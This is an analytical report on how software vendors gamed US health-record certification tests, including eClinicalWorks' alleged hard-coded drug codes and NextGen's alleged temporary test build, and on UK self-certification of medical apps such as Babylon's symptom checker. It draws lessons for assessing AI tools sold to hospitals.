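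### The sixteen drug codes

In 2009 Congress set aside money to move American medicine from paper to electronic records. A doctor could get up to $44,000 through Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, or about $64,000 through Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, according to *Electronic Health Records Creating a ‘New Era’ of Health Care Fraud* (Schulte and Fry, 2019). The government had paid out $38.4 billion by September 2018. Only users of certified software could get the money, so vendors badly needed certification.

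To qualify, a vendor had to attest that its product met the government's criteria and pass a test by an approved independent body. The scheme combined self-declaration with the outside assessment that critics of self-declaration usually ask for.

eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, obtained its certificate in 2013. Under one criterion, the software had to handle RxNorm, a standard set of drug codes. The government alleged that the company typed the 16 codes it needed for the test directly into the software, instead of programming it to look up any code in the full database, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*. It also alleged that the software sometimes failed to check for dangerous drug interactions and did not accurately log what users did.

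According to the government's complaint, as summarised by the trade news site HIStalk in *News 6/2/17* (2017), eClinicalWorks employees warned the certifiers after the 2013 certification that the software didn't really process RxNorm codes. The certifiers tested it again in 2015 using the same protocol, and it passed because the 16 codes were in place.

In May 2017, eClinicalWorks and some of its staff agreed to pay $155 million in a settlement that also covered alleged kickbacks to customers who recommended the software. No court determined liability. In a letter to customers that HIStalk reprinted, the company denied wrongdoing and called the missing codes "completely inadvertent", but it's hard to see how a company could inadvertently type in exactly the codes on the test. It also said that its users had successfully sent more than 500 million prescriptions with a different kind of code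 and that most major pharmacies didn't support RxNorm. That is a fair point about harm, since breaking a technical requirement does not always hurt patients.

Brendan Delaney, who helped install the software at New York City's Rikers Island jail complex, brought the case. He says that senior city health officials and investigators responded with "indifference" to detailed information about the flaws. He filed a False Claims Act suit on 1 May 2015, and the government joined it in January 2017, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's $155M Settlement with Electronic Health Record Vendor* (2017). He received about $30 million. If his account is right, the buyer ignored a warning from someone working on its own installation.

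### What a different test would have caught

Schulte and Fry called certification "essentially an open-book test" because the government gave vendors the questions in advance. The eClinicalWorks case is therefore evidence against independent testing as well as self-declaration. The assessor was independent, had a written criterion and had received a tip, but it still confirmed a declaration that the government later called false. Buyers were arguably worse off than with a declaration alone, because the certificate gave them a reason not to check the software themselves.

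The tester could have fixed this easily by choosing the drug codes at random on the day of the test. If the database held 10,000 codes, software that contained only 16 of them would have had a 0.16% chance of recognising a random code. Random codes also catch less obvious faults. If the software lacked one code in ten, a test with 16 random codes, no longer than the one eClinicalWorks passed, would expose the fault about 81% of the time, and a test with 30 would expose it about 96% of the time.

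Choosing the questions at random does not help if the vendor tests a different product from the one it sells. In its *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2023), the Justice Department accused another records company, NextGen, of doing this. It alleged that NextGen put some of the required functions into a temporary version of a separate product, used it in the 2013 test and didn't tell the certifier. One employee described the approach as "faking the certification", and a manager later wrote that the product "was always hacked to pass". The released software could not record vital signs or produce summaries for referrals.

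NextGen did not keep the temporary product, so the government could not establish exactly what it had done during the test. The company settled the case, which was brought by two nurses who used the software in South Carolina's prison system, for $31 million, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million*.

Testing a customer's copy before certification wouldn't have prevented this with NextGen, which got its certificate in March 2013 and didn't release the product until the autumn. The certifier would have had to return after the release, or compare hashes of the tested and released software, as in an attestable audit.

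John Halamka, who chaired the committee that wrote the certification standards, told Schulte and Fry that the process assumed vendors would take part "in good faith". In a post on The Health Care Blog, a former government official who had worked on certification urged chief executives to ask their teams whether the software they had tested was exactly what every customer could get. "In many cases, the answer is no", the official wrote, often because a vendor charged extra to switch on a function it had certified.

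It is unclear how many vendors cheated. By December 2019, three had settled investigations that included claims of gaming the test, for a total of $357 million, and NextGen settled later. But a consultant who had guided more than 40 vendors through certification commented on HIStalk's article that none of them had done what eClinicalWorks did. Most vendors may well have written real code, but buyers couldn't tell which ones had, because all the certificates looked the same.

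### How often doctors' own declarations failed

The same programme provided a rare, rough measure of how often self-declarations fail when checked. Doctors and hospitals had to attest that they met the government's standards for using the software. An accounting firm then audited almost 50,000 medical professionals, and nearly 28% failed, compared with 5% of hospitals, according to Schulte and Fry. The government recovered $941 million.

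Some of the doctors who failed the audits may have met the standards but lost the paperwork. The auditors checked only 14% of the professionals who received payments, and if they concentrated on suspicious cases, the true failure rate was lower. Even so, the requirements were definite, and a doctor who got them wrong risked having to repay the money. An error rate anywhere near a quarter under those conditions gives reason to doubt claims made with no definite requirement and no auditor.

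The gap between doctors and hospitals also matters. A hospital usually has compliance staff, while in a small practice a doctor fills in the form after work. Small AI vendors are probably more like the small practice, so their mistakes may often be honest ones, but those mistakes are still a problem for a hospital that relies on the vendors.

### More self-declaration after the settlement

In September 2017, less than four months after the eClinicalWorks settlement, ONC announced in *Certification Program Updates to Support Efficiency & Reduce Burden* that it was expanding self-declaration. Vendors would declare their own conformity with 30 of the 55 certification criteria, without laboratory testing. ONC's guidance barred laboratories from asking for information that would "add more rigor" than before.

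ONC had reasonable arguments for dropping the old tests for these criteria. The tests typically consisted of a demonstration or some documents, which a vendor could easily prepare, so buyers lost little without them. Laboratories could also spend more time checking whether systems could exchange data, and certifiers would still investigate complaints.

In the same announcement, ONC also stopped requiring certifiers to carry out random surveillance of at least 2% of the certificates they issued, a change that was harder to defend. Random checks are among the few that a vendor can't rehearse. Without them, the scheme depended mostly on complaints, and ONC officials told Schulte and Fry that they kept no log of those.

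ONC has since required real-world testing in addition to the initial test. Its *Electronic prescribing* (2025) lists this among the conditions for products certified to send prescriptions, the function at the centre of the eClinicalWorks case.

### What an independent overseer could see

The settlement required eClinicalWorks to pay an independent organisation to monitor its software for five years. Quandary Peak Research took on the work and reported to the inspector general of the federal health department. The arrangement included a named assessor with access to the company, twice-yearly reports and penalties for not cooperating, which is about as much as supporters of independent assessment could ask for.

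A June 2025 order in a second lawsuit, *Permenter v. eClinical Works LLC* in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia, describes what happened next. The judge was deciding whether the case could go to trial, so he had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the whistleblowers. eClinicalWorks denied their allegations.

In December 2017 the overseer found that the job of the company's certification team seemed to be passing the test "and little else". That same month, the company obtained a certificate for version 11 of its software. The overseer later reported, relying on the company's figures, that a security issue remained at 1.6% of the customers the company had identified. When it investigated, it found the issue at about 93% of them. In a random spot check, it also found that staff had falsified security reports for three months of 2020.

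In August 2020 the overseer, Quandary Peak, warned the inspector general that it was concerned the software was unsafe and unlikely to become reasonably safe before the agreement ended. eClinicalWorks asked the inspector general to dismiss Quandary Peak, alleging that some of its team had shown ethnic bias. Quandary Peak denied the allegation, and the inspector general refused the request. eClinicalWorks then pursued the claim against Quandary Peak and reached a confidential settlement, under which Quandary Peak replaced key staff, including the team leader, and had to certify that it had not told the government about the settlement. The new leader testified to having no training or education in software security.

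The difference between 1.6% and 93% is the most useful detail for anyone planning to have AI assessed. An independent assessor that repeats the vendor's numbers adds only its reputation. Quandary Peak found the right figure once it did its own checking. The vendor should also have no say in choosing the assessor.

A hospital should still ask to see the hazard log that eClinicalWorks describes in its AI summary, but given the company's history, it would be sensible to test a few entries as well.

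### A judge on what counts as compliance

Three IT contractors filed the second lawsuit in October 2018. Their firm supported about 200 medical providers, most of them eClinicalWorks customers. They say that while fixing customers' software that year, they found that someone without a username or password could open and change patients' records. The government decided not to join the suit.

eClinicalWorks argued that the contractors had shown at most a "difference of reasonable opinion" about whether the software met the certification criteria. The judge rejected this because the criteria were "sufficiently precise" for qualified professionals to judge. One of them requires the software to verify data with a hashing algorithm at least as strong as a named NIST standard, for example, and an expert can look at the code and see which algorithm it uses.

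A vendor accused of falsely claiming alignment with the NIST AI RMF could make the same argument and would be much more likely to succeed, because NIST's subcategories are far looser. The judge's reasoning would apply well to a vendor that named a metric and a limit.

The order also shows why a declaration can be more valuable than a test. Vendors assured ONC that their software met all the criteria, including any that the laboratory had not tested, and they had to disclose known problems. Because such a declaration covers everything the company knows, and not just what a tester tried on one day, it gave the whistleblowers more to challenge than the test result did.

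The case against eClinicalWorks took almost eight years. It settled mid-trial at the end of July 2026, on confidential terms, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Law firms fined $2M over widespread, long-running cover-up in Georgia case* (2026). By then the court had sanctioned the company four times for withholding evidence, including consulting work that "confirmed some of the Relator[s'] allegations", as the judge wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia's *United States ex rel. Permenter v. eClinicalWorks, LLC* (2026). Two law firms that had represented the company agreed to pay $2 million. Because the case settled, there is no verdict on whether version 11 met the criteria. eClinicalWorks had withdrawn that version in June 2022 to resolve a separate ONC review.

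### Devices that manufacturers classify themselves

Manufacturers of Class I medical devices, including many suppliers of AI scribes, certify their own products and decide whether those products belong in the class. Only devices in higher classes need an audit by a notified body, an outside organisation that governments approve to assess devices.

Self-certification still covers some generative AI. X-on Health sells software that collects symptoms from patients over the telephone and summarises them for staff at GP practices. Its *Self-certified Class I Medical Device Workflow Agent* says that the company classified the product as Class I itself and that no notified body had to audit it. The term "self-certified" in the title is clearer than most vendors' wording. But the page also describes Class I devices as posing minimal potential harm, and a practice manager could easily take that as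 the regulator's judgement of this product rather than the company's own.

Symptom checkers show how much depends on the manufacturer's decision. These are programs that ask patients about their symptoms and suggest what might be wrong. Under the MHRA's *Medical device stand-alone software including apps*, those that count as devices are in Class I unless they "allow direct diagnosis", in which case they are in Class IIa and need an outside audit. The MHRA gives these examples:

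| What the software does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Lists every condition that matches the symptoms, in alphabetical order | Not a device |
| Only tells the user where to go, such as a GP or an emergency department | Not a device |
| Shows how likely each condition is | May be a device, usually Class I |
| Provides the diagnosis by itself, or claims to support a clinician in diagnosing | Class IIa |

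The second row is surprising because software that only directs patients is unlikely to count as a medical device, yet the most dangerous thing a symptom checker can do is send someone with a heart attack to a GP next week instead of to hospital now.

### Babylon's symptom checker

Babylon Health, a London company, offered a symptom-checking chatbot as part of its online GP service and said people had used it millions of times. David Watkins, an NHS cancer specialist, repeatedly tested it and posted videos in which it appeared to miss serious conditions, including heart attacks with obvious symptoms. Babylon called Watkins a "troll". It also said that only 20 of his 2,400 tests had revealed "genuine errors" in the software, according to HSJ (2021).

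Babylon acknowledged 20 errors in 2,400 tests, which is less than 1%, but we can infer very little from that rate about how often the chatbot failed patients. Watkins, a doctor, was looking for failures, so his tests were not typical of what patients typed in, and Babylon decided which results counted as errors. A regulator should still want to know about 20 acknowledged errors in a tool for worried patients.

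The MHRA had been analysing safety concerns about the chatbot since 2018. *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (Lintern, 2021) reported that two MHRA officials wrote to Watkins in December 2020 that his concerns were "all valid and ones that we share". They added that several aspects fell outside the MHRA's existing remit and that confidentiality prevented them from saying more about any specific investigation. Patients learned of the regulator's view only because journalists saw the letter.

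Babylon replied that the MHRA had made no public statement about its safety and had imposed no penalty. It also said it had passed several independent assessments in three years. All of this could be true even if the letter was accurate, because a company can pass an assessment of its procedures while its chatbot misses heart attacks.

The gap in the law came partly from Brexit. When the EU's Medical Device Regulation took effect in May 2021, it put software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, so most such software needed an outside audit. Great Britain kept its older rules. Lintern reports that new powers that would have classed software like Babylon's as a medical device were no longer going to come into force. The MHRA's guidance already counts many symptom checkers as devices, so Britain probably lost the higher class and the audit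 that comes with it. Babylon said it was applying for European certification anyway.

Since then, the MHRA's July 2026 guidance has left many AI scribes outside device regulation altogether.

Babylon's chatbot was one of the first apps in the NHS app library in 2017, and a patient who found it there might have assumed that the NHS had tested it. The NHS later removed it because it had decided not to support paid-for tools. Patients couldn't tell from the listing or the removal whether the chatbot could recognise a heart attack.

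### Why some declarations failed in public

Much of what happened seems to have depended on whether the requirement was definite, whether someone outside the company could use or inspect the product, and whether that person had a reason to report what they found.

| Case | Definite requirement | Outside access to the product | Who reported it, or checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks, first case | Yes, named drug codes | Yes, customers ran it | A technician working on an installation, later paid about $30 million | $155 million settlement |
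| NextGen | Yes, listed functions | Yes, nurses used it | Two nurses who could claim a share of any recovery | $31 million settlement |
| eClinicalWorks, second case | Yes, technical security criteria | Yes, contractors could read code left on customers' servers | The three contractors, on the same terms | Confidential settlement |
| Doctors' declarations | Yes | The auditors could ask for proof | A paid accounting firm | Nearly 28% of those audited failed |
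| Babylon | Barely, since the company chose the class | Yes, anyone could try the chatbot | A doctor with no financial reward | A private letter from the regulator |
| "Aligned with the NIST AI RMF" | No | Often to the tool, rarely to the evidence | Perhaps an employee, if federal money is involved | No known case |

Babylon is the most informative case because Watkins had access and persistence but no definite requirement to hold the company to. He convinced the regulator, but little public action followed. The whistleblowers in the records cases could point to a criterion and the money that depended on it. The Illumina settlement suggests that a vaguer standard can sometimes be enough when federal money is involved.

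The table includes only cases that came to light, so it exaggerates how well reporting works. A vendor with a completely false declaration would be missing from it if nobody outside could examine the product and the staff had no reason to speak. The table is better evidence of what it takes to expose a false declaration than of how many there are.

None of the people who reported were buyers. The Health Care Blog offers some reasons: buyers often don't use the software themselves, replacing it takes years, and nobody likes to admit having bought the wrong system. Contracts can also keep customers from reporting. HIStalk noted that eClinicalWorks' 2017 agreement with the government barred the company from using or enforcing contract terms that stopped customers from disclosing patient safety concerns. A hospital buying an AI tool should check for such terms before it signs.

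### How far the comparison carries over to AI guidance

All of these cases involved legal requirements or formal schemes, while the guidance from WHO, NIST and the OECD is voluntary. Records vendors had far more to gain from cheating, because subsidies depended on the certificate, but also far more to lose under the False Claims Act. A NIST badge, by contrast, may win a vendor a few extra sales. It is unclear which effect is larger, so the failure rate of about a quarter among audited doctors is not a reliable estimate of how many claims of alignment with AI guidance are false.

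Training an AI model on a published test is much like typing in 16 drug codes, and hidden or randomly chosen cases would catch both. A vendor that updates its model every month can also sell a different version from the one tested more easily than NextGen could.

The comparison is weakest on who notices the problem. NextGen's users could see that they were unable to record a patient's vital signs, and Watkins could see that a chatbot had overlooked an obvious heart attack. A nurse who uses a sepsis alarm sees individual misses at most, and any tool will miss some cases. If the vendor advertises that the alarm detects 90% of cases and it really detects 75%, someone would have to spend several months counting the alarms and the patients who turned out to have sepsis to find out. In the records cases, the people who exposed the faults found them while doing their ordinary jobs, but with an AI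 tool the hospital would have to assign someone to do the counting.
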